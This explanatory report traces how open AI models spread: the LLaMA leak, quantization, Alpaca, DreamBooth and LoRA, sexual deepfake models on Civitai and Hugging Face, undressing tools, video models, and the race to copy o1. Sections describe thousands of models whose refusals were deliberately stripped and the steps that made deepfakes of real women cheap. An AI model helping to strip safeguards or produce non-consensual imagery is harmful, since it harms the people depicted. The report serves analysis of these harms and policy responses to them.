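Four bits can represent only 16 values, and a single set of 16 values for the whole model would be much too coarse. The first version of llama.cpp therefore divided the weights into blocks of 32 and gave each block its own scale. If the largest weight in a block is 0.21, the program divides it by 7 to get a step of 0.03, then rounds every weight in the block to the nearest whole number of steps, so no weight changes by more than 0.015. A weight of 0.11 becomes 4 steps, or 0.12, and a weight of −0.05 becomes −2 steps, or −0.06.

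Each block holds 32 rounded weights of 4 bits each and a 32-bit scale, for a total of 160 bits, or 5 bits per weight. The file is therefore 6.74 billion × 5 ÷ 8 = 4.2 gigabytes. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold that and still run its other software, but the 16-bit version would not fit.

The programmer Simon Willison tried llama.cpp on the night of its release. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), he describes running the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on his laptop and, the next morning, the 13-billion-parameter version, which took just under 8 gigabytes. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own hardware.

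Within days, people were running LLaMA on smaller machines. Artem Andreenko got the 7-billion-parameter version working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with 4 gigabytes of memory. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023) dates this to Saturday 11 March, but Andreenko's own message is dated 12 March. His machine took about ten seconds per token, probably because the model did not quite fit in memory and the computer had to keep rereading parts of it from storage. On 13 March, Anish Thite ran LLaMA on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, so a 100-token answer would take about 43 minutes. A day later, someone reached one token per second on an older phone.

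### Alpaca: 52,000 examples for under $500

LLaMA was still awkward to use because it had been trained to continue text, so it often continued a question as if it were the opening of a document. Analytics India Magazine reports that when someone asked it about the meaning of life, the reply started sensibly and then drifted to "I'm not really a party girl." OpenAI had dealt with this in GPT-3 by paying people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then training the model on the results.

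Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, replaced most of that human work with an OpenAI model:

1. They began with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier research project, Self-Instruct.
2. They showed three of these at a time to text-davinci-003, an instruction-following descendant of GPT-3, and asked it to continue the list to 20 varied tasks, with answers.
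3. They repeated this until they had 52,000 different examples. OpenAI's charges came to less than $500, or under a cent per example.
4. They fine-tuned the 7-billion LLaMA on the examples. This took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

The $600 total covered only the last step, because Meta had already paid to develop LLaMA and OpenAI had already paid to develop the model that wrote the examples. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its service to develop competing models, and Meta's licence prohibited commercial use, so the Stanford team restricted Alpaca to academic research. The team published the examples and the method, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. It soon shut down its public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

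Once the data and instructions were public, other people made their own versions, and Willison kept a dated log of them. Replicate, a company that runs AI models for customers, had trained its own Alpaca by 16 March. The next day it showed a version of LLaMA that could write dialogue for characters from *The Simpsons*. Fine-tuning it on 60,000 lines of script had taken 90 minutes. By 21 March the researcher Andy Matuschak had used a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca offline on a plane to clear up a question about physics. On 29 March a project called gpt4all released a chatbot as a 3.9-gigabyte download, with ready-to-run programs for Mac, Windows and Linux. Its makers had trained it using 800,000 examples from a newer OpenAI model.

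Alpaca-LoRA, the first LoRA version of Alpaca, appeared in the same week as the original. Its creator, the programmer Eric Wang, repeated Stanford's fine-tuning in a few hours on one RTX 4090, a top gaming card. He applied LoRA to two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. At a rank of 8, LoRA trains two small matrices of 8 × 4,096 numbers each for every matrix it is applied to, so the add-on has 32 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 4.2 million numbers, or 0.06% of the model's size. It contains none of Meta's weights, so people could share it openly even while Meta was trying to remove copies of LLaMA.

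### What the comparison with OpenAI's model rested on

Taori and colleagues wrote that Alpaca behaved similarly to text-davinci-003. Their evidence was a blind test in which the five student authors compared answers from the two models. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With only 179 comparisons, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%, even without any bias from judges who worked on the project. The team acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also noted that Alpaca seemed prone to inventing facts, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the wrong capital for Tanzania.

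This result also may not have applied to the 4-bit version that hobbyists had at home. Willison pointed out that Stanford had probably tested the full 13.48-gigabyte model, and he knew of no good comparison between the two.

In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues published a more careful test, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good or better.

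Standard tests gave a very different picture. General imitation improved none of the scores for knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and it lowered some of them. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31, the results were:

| LLaMA model | Before imitation | After general ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT examples written for this kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
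| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily mistake this style for competence. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge in its original training and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. Switching to a larger LLaMA helped much more than adding more ChatGPT conversations.

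The two kinds of test give very different lags. Alpaca matched text-davinci-003 in the students' preferences about three and a half months after OpenAI released that model, but on tests of knowledge hobbyists had something like GPT-3, which was almost three years old. The longer lag is the better guide to what people could do with LLaMA in March 2023.

The last column of the table is less reassuring, because training on roughly 6,000 examples of one kind of question closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT. Someone who wants a single ability from a closed model may be able to get much of it cheaply if they start with a strong enough open model. Gudibande and colleagues tested only simple methods on models of up to 13 billion weights, and companies have since distilled much stronger models with more success.

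### What Meta did

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told the news site Motherboard that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness (Slashdot, *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that Meta said it would not stop its open research practices.

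Meanwhile, Meta tried to have the copies it could reach taken down. Hugging Face complied with its request of 6 March. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl and said most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

By then the leak was 19 days old, and the repositories held a script for downloading LLaMA, so removing them did not affect the copies people already had. A notice to GitHub also could not stop the torrent, because people who download a file by torrent send pieces of it to one another, so there is no central copy for a company to delete.

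In a June letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that the vetting seemed minimal. They complained that anyone in the world could now use the full model "without monitoring or oversight". Hawley's office published the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

Six weeks later Meta released its next model, Llama 2, for free. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), dated 18 July, let most companies use the model commercially, though firms with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. It required users to follow an acceptable use policy and barred them from using the model's output to improve competing language models, a restriction much like the one OpenAI had placed on its customers. This time Meta also supplied versions trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful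 requests.

It isn't clear how much the leak influenced this decision. Meta had shared OPT-175B with researchers a year earlier and defended that approach after the leak, so it may have been heading towards open release anyway. But within two weeks of the leak, outsiders had made LLaMA run on cheaper machines and answer questions, at no cost to Meta, which showed what they would do with a good small model.

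### Versions without refusals

Meta had not trained LLaMA as an assistant, so the leaked model had no refusals to remove. Refusals appeared in the chatbots people built on it. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became less toxic when trained on more ChatGPT answers, because the models picked up ChatGPT's refusals along with the rest of its style. By May 2023 people were publishing LLaMA chatbots without these refusals, and they later did the same with Llama 2.

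*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, gives the fullest count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 3,471 original language models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. These totals are approximate because 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates.

Until November 2025, people published about 89 originals a month. The rate rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, after someone had automated the work. At least 1,055 accounts have produced one or more.

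Meta's Llama family accounts for 52% of the versions built on identifiable Western models. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new versions at the start of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and Chinese and Western models have had nearly equal shares since. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights are still the most popular, with 41% of the total, for the same reason the 7-billion-weight LLaMA was popular, which is that they fit on a laptop at 4 bits per weight.

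Other accounts usually make the copies, and three of those accounts published 52% of the total. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs expects such removals to achieve little, because copies survive under other names and on other sites. Meta had the same difficulty in LLaMA's first week.

### The misuse people predicted and the misuse on record

On 11 March 2023, Willison listed the harms he expected: spam, automated romance scams, trolling and hate speech, fake news, and automated radicalisation, which worried him most. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted personalised spam and phishing in a tweet that The Verge quoted. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, was more hopeful and argued that earlier open models had done more good than harm.

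Some of the evidence fits the warnings. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend language models that don't refuse requests. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that safeguards would block. The other 75% could be used for good or bad purposes. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

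This is good evidence of intent but weak evidence of harm, because 10a Labs counted software, not victims. A program for writing fraudulent emails may have thousands of users or none. Criminals can also get such emails from closed models, and a victim can't tell which model wrote one. So these figures don't measure how much spam or fraud LLaMA caused, and they don't address radicalisation, which Willison feared most.

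Those early lists left out other uses. The largest group of applications, 37%, is general chatbots without refusals, and other groups are for sexual role-play and sexual stories. The leak was an early sign of the role-play use, since the 4chan user had posted LLaMA in a discussion for people who role-play with chatbots. In 2024 reporters also found that researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences had built a military tool on a Llama model, which Meta said its licence did not allow.

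The leak can explain only a small part of what happened after July 2023, because from then on anyone could legally get Llama 2, a better model. If Meta would have released Llama 2 openly even without the leak, then the leak gave hobbyists and criminals a capable model they could run at home 138 days early.

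## Image and video generators: from DreamBooth to sexual deepfakes

When volunteers got LLaMA running on laptops in March 2023, Willison called it the "Stable Diffusion moment" of language models. Stability AI had deliberately published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, about seven months earlier. Within weeks of that release, outsiders could teach the model to draw a particular person or animal from a handful of photographs, using a method that Google had published but had tried only on a model it kept private.

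LLaMA is hard to connect with particular victims. The evidence about image generators is better because many of the altered models are named after the person they depict, who is nearly always a woman.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | OpenAI releases DALL-E 2 as a closed service |
| August 2022 | Stability AI releases the weights of Stable Diffusion |
| 25 August 2022 | Google researchers publish DreamBooth |
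| 6 September 2022 | A programmer starts an open version of DreamBooth |
| November 2022 | Civitai opens, and its first "Celebrity" model appears |
| 8 December 2022 | Simo Ryu starts a LoRA project for Stable Diffusion |
| August 2024 | Black Forest Labs releases Flux, a better open image model |
| May 2025 | Civitai bans models of real people |
| July 2026 | AI Forensics reports on undressing tools hosted by Hugging Face |
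| 2 December 2026 | An EU ban on "nudification" apps begins to apply |

### Four months from DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion

People made fake nude pictures long before 2022, but Photoshop took skill and time, and the AI tools that spread from 2017 onward gave uneven results. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) credits DALL-E 2 with the change. It could consistently turn a short description into a nearly photorealistic image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

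OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights private and added several safeguards against abuse. It filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, and checked the finished images. Users had to register, and OpenAI could suspend them. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale. Few people had access at first. OpenAI opened a test version to a million users only on 20 July, according to Inverse.

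Stable Diffusion followed in August. It came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and Stability AI could not enforce its terms on private computers. The model had also learned from explicit pictures in its training data, which came from LAION-5B, a huge and barely curated collection of images from the web. In December 2023 a researcher showed that the collection included child sexual abuse material. LAION, which compiled the collection, published a cleaned version in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion's release.

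The first open model of this kind arrived four months after the first closed one. Kamachee and colleagues treat both as having crossed the same threshold of realism but don't compare the quality of their images, so the four-month gap doesn't measure how long open models took to match the closed model's capability.

### How DreamBooth teaches a model one subject

Image generators like these learn by removing noise from pictures. Software adds random noise to a captioned image, and the model tries to recover the original from the noisy version and the caption. Once trained, the model can gradually turn pure noise into a picture that fits a new caption.

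Such a model can draw dogs, but it wasn't trained on pictures of your dog, and a careful description doesn't help much. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) tried many times to describe a yellow alarm clock with a large yellow number three on its face. DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen both produced retro yellow clocks but had trouble with the three.

Their solution was to train Imagen a little further on three to five photographs of the subject. In outline:

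1. Every photograph gets the same caption, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string of letters with hardly any meaning to the model. An ordinary word would bring its old meaning along. If the label were "blue" and the dog were grey, the model would mix up the colours.
2. Training on these pairs ties the string to that one dog. Because the caption also contains the word "dog", the model can use what it already knows about dogs, and can draw this one from behind or in a police uniform though no photograph shows either.
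3. The model also trains on pictures of ordinary dogs that it made itself beforehand, about 200 for each photograph.

Without the pictures of ordinary dogs, two things go wrong. The model memorises the poses and backgrounds in the few photographs it has, and it gradually forgets that other dogs exist, so that any request for a dog produces the same animal. Ruiz and colleagues therefore minimise a sum of two errors:

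total error = E(subject) + λ × E(class)

E(subject) is the average squared difference between the real photographs and the model's attempts to repair them. E(class) is the same measure for the pictures of ordinary dogs, and λ controls how much those pictures count. DreamBooth sets λ to 1. With four photographs, there would be about 800 pictures of ordinary dogs. Training took about 15 minutes on one of Google's AI chips.

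An earlier method for learning individual faces needed around 100 photographs of each person. That many pictures of a film star are easy to find, but most private people have far fewer online. With DreamBooth, a few photographs from a social media account were enough.

The DreamBooth paper's examples are pets and objects such as backpacks, teapots and clocks. In a paragraph on social impact, the paper warns that malicious people might use generated images to mislead viewers, which it calls a common issue with methods that generate or alter content. The paragraph doesn't mention sexual images.

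### Twelve days to an open version

Google had not released Imagen, so outsiders couldn't use DreamBooth as published. In *Dreambooth on Stable Diffusion*, XavierXiao (2022) gives this as the reason for rebuilding the method on a publicly available model. XavierXiao created the project on GitHub on 6 September 2022, 12 days after the DreamBooth paper came out, and was revising the advice to users by 9 September. Someone else may have been faster, but this is the earliest open version with a clear date.

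The job was small because most of the parts were public. The idea came from Google's paper and the weights from Stability AI. XavierXiao adapted the code, with as few changes as possible, from Textual Inversion, a related method that teaches a model a new word without changing the model itself. Keeping Imagen private denied hobbyists its image quality but barely delayed their use of the technique, because a comparable model was free to download in the same month.

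DreamBooth still needed expensive hardware. XavierXiao trained on two Nvidia A6000s, which are workstation cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. On 20 September the programmer found a way to use less, by having the computer recalculate some intermediate results instead of storing them. Hugging Face's *DreamBooth fine-tuning example* lists what later versions required:

| What the user trains | Graphics memory needed |
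|---|---|
| The image model and the part that reads captions | at least 24 GB |
| The image model only | 16 GB |
| The image model only, with much of the data moved to the computer's main memory | under 8 GB, plus about 25 GB of main memory |

The page is undated, but it describes version 0.7.0 of Hugging Face's software, and another project relied on version 0.9.0 by 17 December. So DreamBooth went from running on a Google chip to running on an ordinary gaming card in less than four months.

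The other project belonged to Simo Ryu, an independent researcher who began applying low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to Stable Diffusion on 8 December 2022. Hu and colleagues had devised this small add-on for language models a year and a half earlier. Replicate's *Introducing LoRA* reports that DreamBooth took about 20 minutes and produced a new model of several gigabytes for every subject, while LoRA took as little as eight minutes and produced a file of around 5 megabytes. Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports that Hugging Face had released its own LoRA scripts for Stable Diffusion by February 2023.

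The smaller file size probably mattered more than the shorter training time. A website can store and serve thousands of 5-megabyte files cheaply, and a user who already has Stable Diffusion can easily download and keep many of them.

### Almost 35,000 models of real people

Civitai, the site where most of these add-ons ended up, opened in November 2022, and the first model tagged "Celebrity" appeared there that month. Hawkins and colleagues used that tag to estimate how many of the site's models produce deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. They first checked that the tag almost always marked a model of one real person, usually under that person's name. They then collected the public details of every model with the tag, up to December 2024.

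There were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Uploaders had tagged 80% of them as LoRAs. By December 2024, almost 2,400 new ones were appearing each month, after a jump in August, when the start-up Black Forest Labs released Flux.

A few enthusiasts uploaded a large share of the models. The models came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded only one each, while one account had uploaded 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since tips for all the models totaled about $1,500.

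Of the 100 most popular models, 97 depict women, one depicts a man and two depict mixed groups. Most of the women are actors or musicians. However, more than 1,000 models in the full set have an Instagram tag, and one of those depicts a little-known person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, based on their names and descriptions. They judged that 2,083 were for deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women. Press reports sometimes apply the 96% figure to all 35,000, but it comes from this smaller set. Deepfakes made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions. Among Flux add-ons on Civitai, the share reached 44% in December 2024.

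Hawkins and colleagues took their figures for one model (20 photographs, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory) from model pages and online tutorials. They ran none of the models, for ethical reasons. Some of the most popular models had used around 200 photographs. Still, the figures fit what Ruiz and colleagues and Hugging Face reported for DreamBooth, so there is little reason to doubt that making such a model takes little time and computing power.

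The number of sexual images made with these models is much harder to estimate, because one download may lead to thousands of images or to none. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models as "sexy" but only 0.2% as "nude". Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models of them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by keeping the sample images decent and hinting at the model's purpose. Some uploaders nevertheless wrote in the description that the model was trained on explicit pictures. The count also leaves out private models and those without the tag.

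### The records of abuse

Other organisations have counted complaints, websites and conversations. Kamachee and colleagues bring several of these counts together:

- The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.
- The analysis company Graphika counted over 24 million visitors in September 2023 to 34 websites that sold synthetic intimate images.
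- ActiveFence, a company that monitors online abuse, found that discussion threads about making such images of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023.
- In early 2025 police in several countries arrested 25 people in an operation against a group that shared AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

These figures have different weaknesses. The reports to the National Center also cover grooming guides and other ways of using AI to exploit children. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and website visits don't measure how many images were made. None of the four figures shows which model an offender used. But all four suggest that the problem is growing, and surveys suggest that it has reached ordinary schools. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

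According to Kamachee and colleagues, communities devoted to non-consensual images formed within months of Stable Diffusion's release. At first they mostly targeted celebrities. Private individuals became easy targets once DreamBooth and user-friendly software were available, and dozens of "nudifier" apps later let people with no technical knowledge make the same kind of images.

### Civitai's ban, and where the models went

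In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people because its payment processors objected, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer, but they counted only one tag, and users uploaded thousands more models after their count.

The site gave uploaders brief notice. Users had already begun saving copies earlier in the month, and hundreds of them organised the work on Discord. They moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under meaningless names, so that visitors and moderators couldn't tell what the files were for. 404 Media identified the models using a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich.

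Hugging Face could have used a similar list to check uploads for exact copies of the models that Civitai had deleted, since an exact copy of a file has the same digital fingerprint as the original. This would have missed altered copies. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a spokeswoman said that the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report it. Kamachee and colleagues note that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

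The ban seems to have made these models harder to get, despite the re-uploads. About a tenth of the deleted models are known to have reappeared on Hugging Face, and more copies surely exist on private drives and smaller sites. But people who could once find a model by searching for a name on Civitai now had to know that an archive existed and how to use it. The ban also stopped Civitai from serving as the open market for new models of this kind, which users had been uploading at a rate of thousands a month.

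### Undressing tools that run in a browser

A Hugging Face Space is a web page where a developer offers a working AI tool. Visitors run the tool from their browser, so they don't need a graphics card or a downloaded model. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, examined how people use Spaces for sexual images.

Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a test that started with the most popular image-editing Spaces as of 25 June 2026. The researchers gave each tool an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, so that no real person was involved, and asked in a few plain words for a topless version. Seven of the nine tools complied.

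Next they set up their own image editor, which recorded requests but produced no pictures. They did not present it as a tool for sexual content. In a week it received 1,081 requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 95% of the targets were women. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or around 50, the target was a minor.

Nine tools and one test picture are a small sample, and a single visitor may have sent dozens of the 1,081 requests. The visitors probably weren't typical users of image editors either, because people with innocent requests can use any large closed service and those whose requests are refused there have to look elsewhere. The experiment gives a good idea of what an unmoderated free tool attracts, but it doesn't show that three quarters of all AI image editing is sexual.

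AI Forensics also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced, and none checked the requests. This is a more serious criticism of Hugging Face than hosting files, because a Space is a service, and whoever operates the computers it runs on can refuse requests, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. The usual defence of open models, that nobody can supervise copies on private machines, doesn't apply to Spaces.

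Hugging Face's response is known mainly from a letter that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published on 30 July. In it, Senator Margaret Hassan repeats the company's reported statements that there was a "gap" in the safeguards some developers had adopted, that it was working on this, and that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible. She asked the company to explain by 20 August what it had tried. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

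By then, the European Union had already decided to ban such apps. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that an amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July, added the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*), too recently for there to be any evidence of its effect. The law should be easiest to enforce against companies that advertise an app and take payment for it, because they are much easier to find than a person who runs a modified model at home.

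The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with people who distribute intimate images without consent. But an Arkansas law from April 2025 also lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

### The same pattern in video

Convincing AI video arrived about two years after convincing AI photographs. OpenAI first showed its closed video generator, Sora, in February 2024. The Chinese company Tencent published a paper on its open model HunyuanVideo that December, and Alibaba published one on Wan in March 2025. Nobody has established that either matched the original Sora, so the gaps of 10 and 13 months are only a rough guide to how far open models lagged behind closed ones.

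Kamachee and colleagues studied which open models people use for explicit videos. In October 2025 they chose the ten open model families with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. They searched for each family's name on six Reddit forums, three of them for explicit material, and on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. They then calculated each family's share of the explicit results and its share of the other results, which the table lists in that order.

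| Model family | Reddit posts | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| The other seven | 8% / 52% | 14% / 26% | 1% / 6% |

Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together account for 86% of the explicit results on Reddit. On Civitai, Wan alone accounts for most of the explicit models and nearly all the explicit videos.

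It is less clear whether people prefer these models for explicit material in particular. Wan made 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai, but it also made 91% of the other videos there, so its share mostly reflects its general popularity. The stronger evidence of a particular preference comes from Reddit, where Wan's share of explicit results is two and a half times its share of other results. The models on Civitai provide weaker evidence. Kamachee and colleagues also call HunyuanVideo and another family, LTX-Video, disproportionately explicit, but averaged across their three comparisons, both families have a smaller share of explicit results than of other results.

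A larger limitation is that the searches count explicit content of every kind, including videos of invented people and consenting adults, not only abuse. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model popular for explicit videos in general will also be popular for non-consensual ones. This is plausible, because both uses need a model that can generate naked bodies, but they couldn't check it without looking for the abusive videos.

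The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, provides direct evidence of abuse. It reported that the number of photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it discovered rose by 26,362% (about 265-fold) between 2024 and 2025. An increase that large suggests that it had found very few in 2024, but it also shows that these videos went from being rare to being a regular part of the charity's work within a year.

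### Whether developers' choices change the outcome

Kamachee and colleagues argue that the abuse was foreseeable and that companies could have prevented much of it by removing explicit pictures from the training data, making models harder to retrain and taking down models designed for abuse. The very different histories of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, two models from the same year, seem to support this argument but can't separate the effect of filtering the training data from the effect of running a closed service, because OpenAI filtered the data and also screened requests, checked the results and kept the weights private. Outsiders were also less likely to discover abuse of DALL-E 2, because only OpenAI had a full record of what its users asked for.

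Stability AI provided a better test in November 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion 2.0. The model was just as open as the first, but the company had filtered adult content out of its training data. Hobbyists complained on Reddit that the new model was poor at explicit images, celebrities and artists' styles. Three years later, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit images using three terms and found more than 179,345 results for the first generation of Stable Diffusion and 128 for the second.

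That ratio greatly exaggerates what filtering did to the way people used the model, because hardly anyone used Stable Diffusion 2 for anything. The numbers of modified models on Civitai show this:

| | Explicit models | Other models (approximate) | Explicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 76,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 930 | 17% |

Stable Diffusion 2 had 199 times fewer explicit models than the first version, but also about 80 times fewer of the others. The explicit share was therefore about half as large. Filtering probably contributed to the low adoption too, since users gave the lack of explicit images as a reason for abandoning the model. The filter made the new model much less useful for abuse, but users could go back to the first version, which was still free to download. If Stability AI had filtered the data before its first release, hobbyists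 would have had no unfiltered version to return to, at least until another developer supplied one.

The video models give less support to the argument. According to Alibaba's technical report, the company scored all of Wan's training data for explicit content and filtered it, but Wan still became the leading model for explicit video. Perhaps the filter was weak, but Alibaba published no details and didn't answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues. Six of the ten developers mention no such filtering in their English reports, and none describes testing what happens after a user retrains the model. As Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge, there is too little information to tell whether models from more careful developers were abused less.

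Better methods may exist. In one experiment, researchers altered an image model so that it resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit pictures while still learning from harmless ones. For comparison, the first open version of DreamBooth ran for 800 steps. A determined person can train for longer, so this would make abuse harder but not impossible.

Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent abuse if the developer allows it. Elon Musk's xAI deliberately let its closed video generator, Grok Imagine, produce explicit material. In late December 2025, people began using Grok's image editor to undress real people in photos, and one researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. The developer of a closed model can stop such abuse as soon as it decides to, whereas Stability AI can't withdraw the copies of Stable Diffusion 1 that people have already downloaded.

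Platforms also make a difference, though it is hard to say how large. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled, deepfakes made up 18% of the models from Civitai and 4% of those from Hugging Face, which prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people it represented. But the two sites attract different users, and the researchers used different rules to select models from each.

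Kamachee and colleagues use evidence from online piracy to answer the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that safeguards don't matter once one unsafe model is free to download. When search engines removed links to pirated films and music, legal sales rose by 11 to 14%, although anyone who looked a little harder could still find the copies. An effect of that size would leave most of the abuse in place, and people who want sexual images of a classmate may behave differently from people who want a free film. But many of the offenders are teenagers, and the AI Forensics experiment suggests that plenty of people try whatever tool is in front of them. A refusal from that tool might stop some of them, even though they could still download Stable Diffusion 1.

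## Reasoning models: from o1 to a $50 copy

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the weights private, as it had with DALL-E 2, but this time it also hid part of the output, showing users only a summary of the model's working. It didn't publish the training method either.

On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining how it had trained it. Within weeks, small teams were making their own reasoning models for about $30 to $4,500. Those costs cover only the last and cheapest step. Each team started from a model that a large company had paid to train, and most also relied on worked answers from a second model.

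### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for every token it writes, so writing out intermediate steps lets it spend more computing on a hard question. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. OpenAI improved o1's chain of thought with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 got steadily better with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.

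The o1 models did much better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for the best American high school students. On the 2024 papers, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems at the first attempt and o1-preview solved 45%. The full o1, which OpenAI had tested but not yet released, solved 74%.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the chain of thought. It wanted to read the model's unaltered reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. That meant not training the reasoning to be presentable, so some of it might be unfit to show. OpenAI also mentioned user experience and competitive advantage. Competitive advantage matters most for diffusion, because a rival with thousands of good chains of thought can train its own model on them.

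Competitors still learned from the announcement that the approach worked and that it depended on reinforcement learning, but they lacked the details. Until R1, researchers had only "potentially misleading blog posts" to go on, according to *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects. Some competitors guessed wrong. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions attempts to copy o1 with several models working together and with tree search, which explores many branches of a solution and which R1 turned out not to need.

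So secrecy probably made other developers work harder, but it didn't delay them for long. A second Chinese reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, came out on the same day as R1. Alibaba had released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview before the end of 2024. That model scored 50% on the AIME, a mathematics exam, which was more than o1-preview. But it scored only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview. On mathematics alone, the lag was therefore arguably less than four months.

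### How DeepSeek trained R1

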